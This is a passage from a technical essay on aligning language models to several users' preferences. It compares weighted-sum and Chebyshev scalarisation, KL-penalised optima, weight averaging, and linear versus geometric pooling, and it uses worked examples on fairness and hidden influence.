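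A KL penalty has the same effect in the example. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often, β is 0.1 and μ is 0.5, the trained policy gives the blunt answer 42% of the time, the warm one 42% and the noncommittal one 16%. Each group's expected reward is about 0.48, slightly less than with the coin toss, because the penalty keeps some noncommittal answers.

*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) extends the argument to sequential problems with a KL penalty. The objective there is concave in how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action, though generally not in the policy's probabilities. The paper concludes that if the policies keep visiting every state, each weighting has one best policy and varying the weights covers the whole front.

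### Where the limit does apply

If the developer turns randomness off, so that the assistant always picks its most probable next token, the coin toss is no longer possible. The noncommittal answer is then on the front again, but no weighted sum selects it. This matters most for a single prompt, because across two similar prompts a deterministic assistant could answer one bluntly and the other warmly, which again earns each group 0.5 on average.

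*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) shows the problem in small test environments. The experiments used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and ordinarily settles on the best one. With 11 settings of the weights, Q-learning on the weighted sum had trouble finding solutions where the known Pareto front curves inward. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of trade-offs instead of reducing the rewards to one number, found most of the front.

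A network may also be unable to represent the mixture. Suppose a model's only adjustable setting is its tone, and it always answers in exactly that tone. Halfway between blunt and warm, it gives the noncommittal answer and earns (0.4, 0.4). No setting produces blunt answers half the time and warm ones the other half, so the model's front has a dent. Large language models are far more flexible, because they can give substantial probability to two different openings and continue each one consistently. Still, a small LoRA correction might not be able to represent every mixture, and the theorem of Lu, Herman and Yu assumes that every policy is available. A developer can get around a network's limits by storing both models and tossing a coin to decide which one answers.

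Another difficulty arises when the group's welfare is a non-linear function of expected rewards, such as their product. As long as welfare goes up with each reward, its maximum is on the Pareto front, so some weighted sum still reaches it. But the right weights depend on which rewards are attainable, so they can't be deduced from the welfare function alone. Suppose the blunt answer is worth 1 to the users who like it, but the warm answer is worth only 0.5 to the users who like that one. If the assistant is blunt with probability $p$, the product of expected rewards is $0.5\,p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is one half. Equal preference weights would make the assistant blunt every time, because the blunt answer is worth more. Only μ = 1/3 makes the even mixture optimal, and without a penalty it makes every other mixture optimal too.

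The weights therefore have to come from a search. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) turns the search for the max-min policy into a convex optimisation over the weights. Evaluating each candidate weighting means solving an ordinary weighted-sum problem. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) points out that a fair policy learned for one fixed set of user preferences does not generalise to others, and proposes learning a set of policies.

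The most serious limit concerns fairness within each response, which is measured by multiplying the two rewards before averaging. The product is 0 for the blunt answer, 0 for the warm one and 0.16 for the noncommittal one. A coin toss between blunt and warm therefore has an average product of 0, although the product of its average rewards is 0.25. The noncommittal answer has the highest average product, but no weighted sum selects it. If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability, training on any weighted sum makes the noncommittal answer less likely, whatever the value of β.

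The appropriate standard depends on the use. A person who chats with an assistant every day might accept getting a fair share of answers in their preferred style, but two colleagues who must both rely on the same summary of a dispute gain little from knowing that the coin flip could have favored the other person's preference.

For single responses, the remedy is to compute the product for each response and use it as the training reward. Longer interactions are harder because the best next step depends on who has already benefited. If the first answer pleased only one group, the second should perhaps please the other. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2023) study this problem and give an approximation algorithm for smooth functions of the accumulated rewards. The algorithm's policies depend on the time and the rewards so far.

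### Do concave fronts defeat weighted sums in alignment?

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that fixed weights provably fail on non-convex fronts, and that this is especially serious for language models because the mapping from parameters to expected rewards is non-convex. The first claim is correct, but a non-convex mapping doesn't imply a non-convex front. Consider a policy with one adjustable number per response, which it converts into probabilities with a softmax. Its expected reward is not a concave function of those numbers, yet the policy can get arbitrarily close to any distribution over responses, so its front is convex. The non-convex mapping can make training stop at a poor solution, but that is a failure of optimisation rather than of the weighted sum.

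Their experiments are easier to explain as a problem with optimisation. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. One of their methods keeps the developer's reward weights but increases the reward whenever training finds a new, undominated trade-off. With one training algorithm and weights that favoured accuracy, this raised average accuracy from 0.789 to 0.805 and clarity from 0.977 to 0.988, and shortened responses from 837 to 827 tokens. Other settings gave mixed results.

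If one model beats another on every reward, it also has a higher weighted sum for any positive weights. So, unless the better model incurred a larger KL penalty, the fixed-weight run failed to maximise its own objective. Gains on every reward suggest that changing the reward during training helps the optimiser, but they aren't evidence of a dent, a region where every attainable compromise falls short of the straight line between two trained models' rewards. In that region, a developer would do better on average by choosing at random between those two models than by using any compromise.

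He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, likewise criticise fixed weights for favouring some objectives and neglecting others. When they trained GPT-2 to write long, positive film reviews, their algorithm, PAMA, did better on both rewards than a fixed weighted sum, so the same explanation could apply. PAMA is guaranteed in theory to converge to a Pareto stationary point, where some weighted sum of the objectives has zero gradient, which is necessary but not sufficient for Pareto optimality. In a later comparison, Lu, Wang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.36 for PAMA on the mathematics problems, against about 0.83 for fixed weights under the same training algorithm. They had to reimplement PAMA because its code was not public, so the comparison may understate its performance.

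Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the argument more concrete in *ParetoHqD*. They plot the rewards of individual responses in a dataset and observe that, on a concave front, only the endpoints have the highest weighted score, as in the three-answer example. This is a good objection to picking training examples by weighted score, because the in-between examples never come first. They add that very different responses can have the same weighted score, such as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) at equal weights, so a training set chosen this way could mix very different styles.

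But their stated goal is to optimise a policy's expected rewards, and concavity among the rewards of individual responses does not imply concavity among those averages. They say only that concave fronts may arise in alignment. Their method represents a preference as a direction in the space of rewards and fine-tunes on high-scoring responses close to that direction. This could be valuable if users want every response to strike their preferred balance of rewards. The method outperformed five others on two alignment tasks, but that does not establish that the policies' front was concave.

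### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced compromises

Even on a convex front, equal steps in the weights usually produce unequal steps in the outcome. Das and Dennis explain that this happens because the weights correspond to the slope of the front. A small change in μ moves the optimum a long way where the slope hardly changes, while a wide range of weights gives nearly the same point at a sharp corner.

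Take only the blunt and warm answers, with a reference model that gives each half the time, and set β to 0.1. Direct training makes the answer blunt with probability

$$p(\mu) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2\mu-1)/\beta}}$$

| Preference weight μ on the blunt reward | Share of blunt answers |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8% |
| 0.4 | 11.9% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 0.6 | 88.1% |
| 0.7 | 98.2% |

If a developer trained eleven models at weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, eight of them would use one style at least 98% of the time. Getting blunt answers 75% of the time would require a μ of about 0.555. A larger penalty makes the share of blunt answers change more evenly as μ increases, but it also narrows the range. At β = 1, the share only varies between 27% and 73%.

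Jiang and colleagues derive how fast the outcome moves along the front as μ changes. When the model makes a single choice of response, the speed is

$$v(\mu) = \frac{\sqrt{\mu^2+(1-\mu)^2}}{\beta}\;\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\mu}\big[r_1(y)-r_2(y)\big]$$

where $\pi_\mu$ is the policy trained with weight μ. The variance is large when the policy divides its probability between responses that the two rewards rate very differently. In the two-answer example, the outcome moves about 13 times as fast at μ = 0.5 as at μ = 0.7.

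SURF uses this relationship to choose reward weights. It begins with evenly spaced weights, trains a model for each, and measures the distances between neighbouring outcomes. It then picks new weights that should make those distances equal and continues training from the existing models. Jiang and colleagues tested it on summaries of Reddit posts with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and two rewards, for quality and faithfulness. With the same training budget, the standard deviation of the distances fell from 0.65 to 0.30 times their average. The hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of outcomes the trained models match or beat, rose from 3.76 to 4.03. Rewarded soups reached a hypervolume of only 0.75, though the model was small and training was limited.

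Equal spacing is useful for offering users a varied range of options, but it depends on the units of the rewards. If a developer doubles one reward's scale, the equally spaced points move. Equal spacing therefore does not identify the compromise a group would choose.

### Chebyshev scalarisation

Chebyshev scalarisation, which many papers spell "Tchebycheff", replaces the weighted sum with the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. If $z_k$ is the best value one hopes for on reward $k$, it minimises

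$$\max_k\; \mu_k\,\big(z_k - R_k(\pi)\big)$$

In the three-answer example, with an ideal point of (1, 1) and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for both the blunt and warm answers and 0.3 for the noncommittal one. The method therefore selects the noncommittal answer, which no weighted sum can do. If the policy can randomise, the coin toss has a largest weighted shortfall of only 0.25, so the method selects it instead. If the developer applies the formula to each response separately, the coin toss no longer helps, and the method selects the noncommittal answer again.

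*GaussianPSL* (2025) cites the general result that every Pareto-optimal solution is a Chebyshev solution for some weights, although those weights aren't known in advance. When the front has no dents, the Chebyshev method reaches no compromises that a weighted sum can't, but its weights have a different role, setting the ratio between the shortfalls. With only the blunt and warm answers and no KL penalty, a weight of 0.75 on the blunt reward gives exactly 75% blunt answers. This match depends on the example's straight front and would not hold for other fronts.

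Training with the Chebyshev formula is harder. The maximum depends on whichever objective is furthest behind, so the direction of training can change abruptly when a different objective becomes the furthest behind. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, report that this often makes deep reinforcement learning unstable. Their robot-learning method uses a smoother approximation when the objectives conflict. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a resource-allocation benchmark, a smoothed version was the most robust on highly non-convex fronts, but using it required estimating the ideal point during training. In the Q-learning experiments of *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, the Chebyshev formula found more of the front than a weighted sum but still left gaps.

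Being able to reach compromises that a weighted sum misses also has little value when the objectives barely conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses Chebyshev scalarisation to improve the software that surrounds an AI agent. On one of its coding benchmarks, the front contained only two versions of the software in the early rounds, and by the last round a single version was best on both objectives.

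Any method that reproduces a weighted sum has the same limits, including weight averaging where it matches direct training exactly. Such an average could reach every Pareto-optimal balance of the penalised scores, but it would switch from mostly warm to mostly blunt answers over a narrow range of preference weights. Even if the two groups would rather share the noncommittal answer than take turns, no choice of weights would make that answer the most common one.

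## When averaging weights amounts to averaging rewards

Averaging the weights of separately trained models can produce nearly the same model as training one model directly on the weighted sum of their rewards. The argument uses an exact result about the best policy under a KL penalty and an approximation for small changes to a network's weights.

### The best policy for a weighted sum

As noted earlier, the best policy for a single reward $r$ under a KL penalty is

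$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why no other policy does better, solve this equation for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into the penalised objective. For any policy π, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

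The first term on the right is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique optimum. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives this proof. The same identity shows that a policy's penalised score falls short of the best one by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*, as *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) states.

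Researchers call the logarithm of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ the implicit reward. At the optimum, it equals $r(y)/\beta$ minus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. One can therefore compute the reward differences between responses, in units of $\beta$, from a trained model and its reference model, without the reward model.

Now replace $r$ with the weighted sum $\sum_i \mu_i r_i$, and let $\pi_i$ be the best policy for reward $r_i$ alone. The best policy for the sum is

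$$\pi^*_\mu(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\sum_i \mu_i r_i(y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i(y)^{\mu_i}$$

The last step works because the preference weights sum to one, so the copies of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the separate policies combine into one. Multiplying the policies' probabilities, each raised to the power of its preference weight, is the same as taking a weighted average of their logarithms. Geometric pooling does this and then renormalises, so the target of direct training is the geometric pool of the separately trained optima.

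*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives this result and extends it to other penalties, each of which gives a different kind of average. For example, if the developer penalises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, the optimum averages the reciprocals of the probability ratios, up to a constant. The pool is therefore geometric because of the usual KL penalty, not because of any principle of fairness.

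Suppose the reference model gives a blunt, a warm and a balanced answer equally often, and β is 1. The first user's rewards for the three answers are 2, 0 and 1.5, and the second user's are 0, 2 and 1.5. The linear pool in the table averages the two models' probabilities directly. A developer would get the same probabilities by tossing a coin to decide which model answers.

| | Blunt | Warm | Balanced |
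|---|---|---|---|
| First user's model | 0.574 | 0.078 | 0.348 |
| Second user's model | 0.078 | 0.574 | 0.348 |
| Linear pool | 0.326 | 0.326 | 0.348 |
| Geometric pool | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.452 |
| Geometric pool, first user's rewards doubled | 0.377 | 0.139 | 0.484 |

The averaged rewards are 1, 1 and 1.5, and training directly on them gives exactly the geometric pool. The geometric pool's penalised score is 1.196, and the linear pool's is 1.174. The gap of 0.022 is the KL divergence of the linear pool from the geometric pool, as the identity implies.

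### Small changes to the weights

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. It then exponentiates the logits and rescales them to get probabilities, so the logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus a normalising term. Logits are complicated functions of the weights, but any smooth function is close to a straight line over a short enough distance. If adding one small update vector to the weights raises a logit by 0.2 and adding another lowers it by 0.1, adding half of each should raise it by about 0.05.

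Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, apply this reasoning to both the logits and the normalising term. They prove that, to first order in the size of the updates,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{avg}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \;\approx\; \sum_i \lambda_i \log\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The coefficients that mix the weights also mix the implicit rewards. When the mixing coefficients sum to one, the right-hand side describes the geometric pool of the ingredient models. If each ingredient is the best policy for its own reward, setting λ = μ gives approximately the policy that direct training is meant to produce. This supports the practice of using the preference weights as the mixing coefficients, which the two working hypotheses of Rame and colleagues do not justify.

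The error grows with the square of the size of the updates. For example, if an update of $t$ changes a logit by $t + t^2$, updates of 0.1 and −0.1 change it by 0.11 and −0.09, which average 0.01. Averaging the weights cancels the updates and leaves the logit unchanged, so the error is 0.01. For updates of 1 and −1, the error is 1, a hundred times as large. The error bound of Liu and colleagues also depends on the length of each separate update as well as the length of their combination. The average of two models trained for users with opposite preferences can therefore be very close to the reference model while the approximation is still poor.

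A subtler error arises because language models write one token at a time. If the logits were exactly linear in the weights, averaging the weights would give exactly the geometric pool of the next-token probabilities, however much those probabilities had changed. Direct training, however, aims at the pool of whole responses. Suppose one user's model gives a blunt answer 50% of the time, a formal warm answer 49% and a casual warm answer 1%, and the other user's model swaps the two warm percentages. Pooling whole responses gives the blunt answer a probability of 78%, because each warm answer is rare in one of the models. Pooling token by token, with an opening that reveals only whether the answer is blunt or warm, leaves the blunt answer at 50%, because the models agree at the opening and differ only later. The two kinds of pooling agree to first order, but these two models are far enough apart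 for the higher-order difference to be large.

### The conditions, and one test of them

The argument needs four conditions:

- The ingredient models start from the same reference model, and the KL penalty in each training refers to that model.
- The updates are small enough for the logits to change almost linearly.
- Every ingredient is trained with the same β.
- Each training run ends near the best policy for its reward.

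If they all held exactly and the token-by-token error were negligible, Rame and colleagues' second working hypothesis would follow for the penalised scores, and λ would equal μ.

Developers can meet the first and third conditions by design, but the fourth depends on how well training works. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a version of the link between rewards and log ratios for token-level decisions. It cautions that the theorem describes an exact fit, which neural networks may not reach in practice.

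Some training algorithms also have a different optimum. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) analyses PMD-MEAN, which replaces the term containing $Z$ with the average reward because $Z$ is hard to compute. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, the penalty coefficient is 0.1 and the model starts out right 30% of the time. The KL optimum would raise the log-odds of a right answer over a wrong one by 10. The paper's formulas imply that one round of PMD-MEAN raises them by about 4.2, or by about 9.1 if the model starts out right 90% of the time. With such an algorithm, the implicit reward depends on both the reward and how often the model was already right.

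Liu and colleagues tested the second condition. They used SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and three specialists for mathematics, programming and following instructions, all trained by reinforcement learning from one reference model. They added the three update vectors, multiplied the sum by a scale, and added the result to the reference model's weights. They measured how well the specialists' combined implicit rewards predicted the merged model's implicit rewards over 38 million tokens. At a scale of 0.75, the prediction accounted for 93.5% of the variance. At 1.5, this fell to 55.7%, and the merged model's average accuracy was 22.5%, below the reference model's 25.4%.

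An equal average of three models corresponds to a scale of one third, which is closer to the reference model than either of these settings, so the approximation should be better there. But the specialists had learned skills and did not represent users. The implicit rewards for mathematics and programming had a correlation of 0.31, and those for instruction-following had almost none with either. Users who want opposite things would have strongly negatively correlated rewards on the prompts that divide them, and this test included no such case. The regression also allowed any slope and intercept, so a high R² shows that the merged model's implicit rewards rise in proportion to the predicted ones, but they could all be too large or too small, as if the developer had used a different β.

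Making the coefficients sum to one also lowered the score, from 31.3% for adding the three update vectors in full to 28.2% for averaging them equally. When rewards concern different prompts, averaging leaves each reward with a third of its strength, as if β had tripled. Direct training on an equally weighted sum would dilute them in the same way. A user with strong views on a subject that nobody else cares about would lose most of their influence over it, even though no one disagrees.

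### Hidden voting power

In the last row of the table, the first user's rewards are doubled from 2, 0 and 1.5 to 4, 0 and 3. The user's ranking and the mixing coefficients are unchanged, but the pool now gives the blunt answer 38% of the time and the warm one 14%. On the original scale, the first user's expected reward rises from 1.23 to 1.48, and the second user's falls from 1.23 to 1.00.

Changing β has the same effect. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* notes that multiplying the reward and β by the same factor leaves the best policy unchanged, so only their ratio matters. Halving β in the first user's training is equivalent to doubling that user's rewards. If $c_i$ is the factor that multiplies user $i$'s rewards and $\beta_i$ is the penalty in that user's training, the preference weight that the user actually receives is

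$$\mu_i^{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\lambda_i\,c_i/\beta_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j\,c_j/\beta_j}$$

In the example, the effective weights are two thirds and one third, although both mixing coefficients are one half. The sum is also 1.5 times as strong, as if β had fallen to 2/3.

The length of training also affects each user's influence. If a developer stops the second user's run when the implicit rewards have reached half their final size, the first user again gets twice the influence. Stopping both runs after the same number of steps does not solve this, because some rewards are easier to learn than others. Training may finish much sooner for a user whose wishes need only a small change from the reference model than for one whose wishes need a large change.

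Direct training is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards, but it uses the same β and a single training run for all of them. With weight averaging, differences in β or between the separate training runs can also give someone more influence without anybody deciding to do so. Rewards fitted to choices already favour users who choose consistently. In the earlier example, one user picks the blunt answer 95% of the time and another picks the warm one 73% of the time. The equal geometric pool of their models at β = 1 picks the blunt answer 73% of the time.

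These differences can be large. For Liu and colleagues' specialists, the mean square of the implicit reward on each specialist's own prompts was 0.18 for mathematics, 0.69 for programming and 2.40 for following instructions. The typical implicit reward was therefore about 3.7 times as large for instructions as for mathematics. If users' models differed by as much, equal mixing coefficients would give users very unequal influence.

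A developer can measure implicit rewards after training and adjust λ to compensate, but must first decide what equal influence means. Giving every user's implicit rewards the same spread would cancel accidental differences in β and training length, but also real differences in need, as rescaling does in the Pell Grant example.

Liu and colleagues tried a related correction when they chose coefficients to preserve as much as possible of each specialist's implicit reward. Average accuracies were 29.0% to 30.9% when they measured the losses relative to each specialist's own mean square, and 31.2% to 32.5% when they did not. Accuracy is a reasonable aim for combining skills, but it doesn't show whether users have a fair share of influence.

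### What linear and geometric pooling preserve

Statisticians and philosophers have long studied linear and geometric pooling as ways to combine experts' opinions. Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed the early work in *Combining Probability Distributions*, and Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) report in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* that no rule is universally accepted still. The same mathematics applies to language models if each possible response replaces a possible state of the world.

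| Property | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| If all the distributions are identical, the pool is the same distribution | Yes | Yes |
| The pooled probability of a type of response depends only on the separate probabilities of that type | Yes | No |
| The pooled probability stays between the lowest and highest separate ones | Yes | No |
| Updating before or after pooling gives the same result | No | Yes |

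The second property is eventwise independence. Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that linear pools are the only rules with both this property and the first one when there are more than two possible states. They think eventwise independence reflects a democratic idea, that the group's opinion on an issue should depend only on its members' opinions on that issue. Geometric pooling violates it in the example with formal and casual warmth. Both models are warm half the time, but the pool of whole responses is warm only 22% of the time, because the users disagree about which kind of warmth they want.

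The table of blunt, warm and balanced answers illustrates the third property. Both users' models and the linear pool give the balanced answer 34.8% of the time, but the geometric pool gives it 45.2%.

The last property is external Bayesianity, which means that a group of experts reaches the same opinion whether its members learn a piece of evidence before or after they pool their views. Learning the evidence multiplies each probability by a factor and renormalises. Adding a common reward to every model's training changes the model's probabilities in the same way, so a developer who wants geometric pooling can add a safety reward to each model's training or apply it once to the pool, with the same result.

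With linear pooling, the result depends on whether unacceptable answers are filtered out before or after pooling. Suppose the first user's model gives answer A 9% of the time, answer B 1%, and an unacceptable answer 90%. The second user's model gives A 9%, B 81%, and the unacceptable answer 10%. If a filter removes the unacceptable answer from each model before pooling, equal linear pooling gives A and B 50% each. If the filter comes after pooling, A gets only 18%, because the first user's model put most of its probability on the removed answer and so has little influence on the choice between A and B. Geometric pooling gives A and B 50% each in either order.

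This stability resembles Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) points out that removing an option from every distribution does not change the pooled odds between the remaining options. The paper also cites a partial converse by Genest. If a rule is externally Bayesian and the pooled value for each option depends only on that option and the probabilities the separate distributions assign to it, the rule must be geometric pooling with coefficients that sum to one.

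In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) present an impossibility result similar to Arrow's. No rule can preserve unanimity, satisfy eventwise independence and external Bayesianity, and avoid giving one person all the influence. They doubt that external Bayesianity is always desirable. If one racing expert thought it likely that a horse had won yesterday and another thought it unlikely, news that it did win is a reason to trust the first expert more from then on. This objection is weaker for tastes, since no news could show that a user who likes warm answers was right.

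*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) concludes that linear and geometric pooling each succeed where the other fails. One objection it raises to linear pooling is that the pool can contain a correlation that every individual thinks is absent. Suppose the first user's model is blunt 90% of the time and, independently, short 90% of the time, while the second user's model is warm and long equally often. The linear pool mostly gives blunt short answers and warm long ones, each 41% of the time. The geometric pool keeps tone and length independent and gives all four combinations 25% of the time each. Half its answers are therefore blunt and long or warm and short, styles that together make up only 18% of each separate model's answers. The correlation in the linear pool keeps each user's preferred style intact here, though it may look like an error when pooling experts' judgments.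 Dietrich and List add that geometric pooling does not preserve independence between all pairs of events either. It does so in this example because tone and length together fully describe each response.

Which properties matter depends on what the pool is for. Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a good way to use evidence. They support geometric pooling when experts have the same information but interpret it differently. When each expert has private information, they recommend multiplying the opinions, which makes the pool more confident than the individual experts where they agree. Adding the update vectors in full, as in the tests with specialist skills, roughly corresponds to this multiplication, with the reference model as the experts' shared starting opinion. The arguments about evidence don't directly apply to users who want different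 things. The procedural argument for linear pooling is closer to their situation, but it isn't a reason to prefer a lottery over a compromise that everybody likes.

### Shared second choices and the spread of opinion

Averaging logarithms penalises any response that one of the models rarely gives. If one model gives a response 50% of the time and the other gives it 0.01% of the time, the geometric mean of the two probabilities is 0.7%. A response that both give 5% of the time has a geometric mean of 5%, so it is about seven times as common after averaging. With equal coefficients, a near-zero probability in one user's model nearly rules out a response, which helps responses that are everybody's second choice.

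In the three-answer example, the balanced answer is the most common in the geometric pool whenever both users value it at more than 1, the midpoint between their best and worst answers. If they value it at 1.2 instead of 1.5, it is still the most common answer in the geometric pool, at 38%, but the least common in the linear pool, at 28%. In the earlier examples, each group valued the noncommittal answer at only 0.4, below the midpoint of 0.5, so no choice of weights gave it the highest weighted sum.

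For the same reason, averaging weights does not reproduce the population's spread of opinion. Suppose 70% of users prefer blunt answers and 30% prefer warm ones, each by one point, and β is 0.1. Each group's model gives that group's preferred answer almost every time, so a linear pool weighted by group size is blunt 70% of the time. The geometric pool is blunt 98% of the time, the same as direct training at a preference weight of 0.7 in the earlier table. Meeting Wu and Bodhwani's third target, giving each answer as often as the population would, therefore requires something closer to linear pooling, such as drawing one of the models at random for each request.

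No single λ fixes this for all prompts. A mixing coefficient of about 0.54 on the blunt model would bring the geometric pool to 70% blunt answers on this prompt. On another prompt, where the same users divide the same way but care a fifth as much, that coefficient would give 54%, while the linear pool would give 65%.

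## When averaged weights miss the best compromise

Averaging weights closely matches training directly on the weighted sum of rewards when the updates are small enough for the network to respond almost linearly. With larger updates, the model weights that maximise this sum can lie off the line between the separately trained models, in which case no mixing coefficient produces them. Even when they lie on the line, the mixing coefficient that produces them may differ from the preference weights.

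### Rewards of equal shape

Think of a user's average reward as a hill over the space of possible weights, with its peak at that user's ingredient model. Close to the peak, any smooth hill looks like a parabola. Rame and colleagues first assume that each hill falls away equally fast in every direction:

$$R_i(\theta) = R_i(\theta_i) - \eta_i\,\|\theta-\theta_i\|^2$$

The curvature $\eta_i$ sets how quickly user $i$ loses reward as the model moves away from $\theta_i$. Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero shows that its maximum is an average of the ingredient models, with mixing coefficients

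$$\lambda_i = \frac{\mu_i\eta_i}{\sum_j \mu_j\eta_j}$$

Suppose two users, Ines and Omar, each have a preference weight of one half. Their ingredient models are one unit apart, and the curvature is 1 for Ines and 4 for Omar. The best mixing coefficients are then 0.2 for Ines's model and 0.8 for Omar's. Compared with having their own models, Ines loses 0.64 and Omar loses 0.16, an average of 0.40. With an even mix, Ines loses 0.25 and Omar loses 1, an average of 0.625. Using the preference weights as the mixing coefficients λ therefore gives a worse result, even though the best compromise is on the line between the two models.

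A developer could find the best coefficients without measuring curvature. Let $\Delta_1$ be what Ines would lose by using Omar's model instead of her own, and $\Delta_2$ what Omar would lose by using hers. The best coefficients are proportional to $\mu_i\Delta_i$. In this example, $\Delta_1 = 1$ and $\Delta_2 = 4$.

This differs from the earlier result that λ should equal μ because the hill model has no KL penalty. Without one, doubling Omar's rewards makes his hill steeper but doesn't move its peak, so his ingredient model stays the same and λ has to account for the strength of his preferences. With a KL penalty, doubling his rewards already gives him more influence on the average, as shown earlier.

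The penalty also gives the hills similar shapes. A policy's penalised score falls short of the best score by β times a KL divergence, and near the best policy this shortfall is roughly quadratic in the weights. Its curvature depends on the model and the prompts, and hardly at all on the reward. If all users share the same β and prompts, and the updates are small, every hill has the same shape and λ = μ is correct.

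### Users who care about different things

Now suppose that Ines and Omar disagree about two weights. Ines's ingredient model is at (0, 0) and Omar's is at (1, 1). It may help to think of the weight $x$ as setting an answer's tone and $y$ as setting its length, though single weights in a real network have no such meaning. Omar cares four times as much as Ines about tone, and Ines cares four times as much as Omar about length:

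$$R_1 = -(x^2 + 4y^2), \qquad R_2 = -\big(4(x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2\big)$$

With equal preference weights, the best compromise is (0.8, 0.2), which gives Omar most of what he wants on tone and Ines most of what she wants on length. Each gives way on what matters less to them, which is how people who negotiate often do better than splitting every difference. Each gets a reward of −0.8. Averaging the ingredient models cannot produce this compromise, because a single λ moves both weights by the same fraction. The best point on the line between the models is the midpoint, where each user gets −1.25.

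This example is consistent with the first working hypothesis, that an average does at least as well on every reward as a lottery over its ingredients. A coin toss between the two ingredient models would give each user −2.5 in expectation, and the midpoint achieves almost three quarters of the possible improvement over that. But the example contradicts the second hypothesis, that the averages cover the Pareto front. Only the two ends of the line are on the front, and for every average in between there is another model that both users prefer.

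*Model Merging* (2026) explains that tests of linear mode connectivity would not detect this problem, because they compare performance along the line between two networks only with the average performance of the two networks themselves. Both networks perform well when they have learned the same task, but when users want different things, each network serves some users badly.

Rame and colleagues prove a limit on how much the best average can lose. They assume that there are two rewards, that both are exactly quadratic in the weights, and that each ingredient model sits at the peak of its own reward. They also assume that the rewards curve along the same axes, as in the example, though possibly by different amounts. Write μ for the preference weight on $R_2$ and $M$ for the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures along any axis. The gap between the best possible weighted sum and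 the best one on the line is then at most

$$\frac{\mu^2(1-\mu)^2\,(M\Delta_1-\Delta_2)(M\Delta_2-\Delta_1)}{\big(\mu(1-\mu)(M-1)^2+M\big)\big((1-\mu)\Delta_1+\mu\Delta_2\big)}$$

If both users would lose the same amount Δ by using the other's model, this simplifies to

$$\frac{\mu^2(1-\mu)^2(M-1)^2}{\mu(1-\mu)(M-1)^2+M}\,\Delta$$

In the example, $M$ is 4, Δ is 5 and μ is one half, so the bound is 0.45. The actual gap between −0.8 and −1.25 is also 0.45, so the bound can't be any tighter.

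| Largest curvature ratio $M$ | Greatest possible loss at equal weights, as a share of Δ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 9.0% |
| 10 | 16.7% |
| No limit | 25% |

In this symmetric case, each user always loses a quarter of Δ at the midpoint, because halving the distance from a peak divides the loss by four. At the bottom of the table, the users care about entirely separate weights, so the best model would satisfy both completely, but each still loses a quarter of Δ with the averaged model.

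If the hills have the same shape, $M$ is 1 and the line contains the best compromise however far apart the peaks are, so strong disagreement does not by itself cause a gap. But in a real network, the quadratic assumption is less plausible when the peaks are far apart.

It is unclear how informative the bound is for language models. $M$ is a maximum over all the axes, so a single direction that matters to only one user can make it very large. The proof also gives the exact loss. Each axis has its own ideal mixing coefficient, and the loss is proportional to the variance of these ideals, with more weight on axes where the ingredient models differ and the rewards are steep. A few extreme axes would therefore do little harm if the models barely differ along them.

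### Fisher merging

One remedy is to let the mixing coefficients vary between weights. If $H_i$ is the matrix of curvatures of user $i$'s reward, the best compromise is

$$\theta^* = \Big(\sum_i \mu_i H_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_i \mu_i H_i\,\theta_i$$

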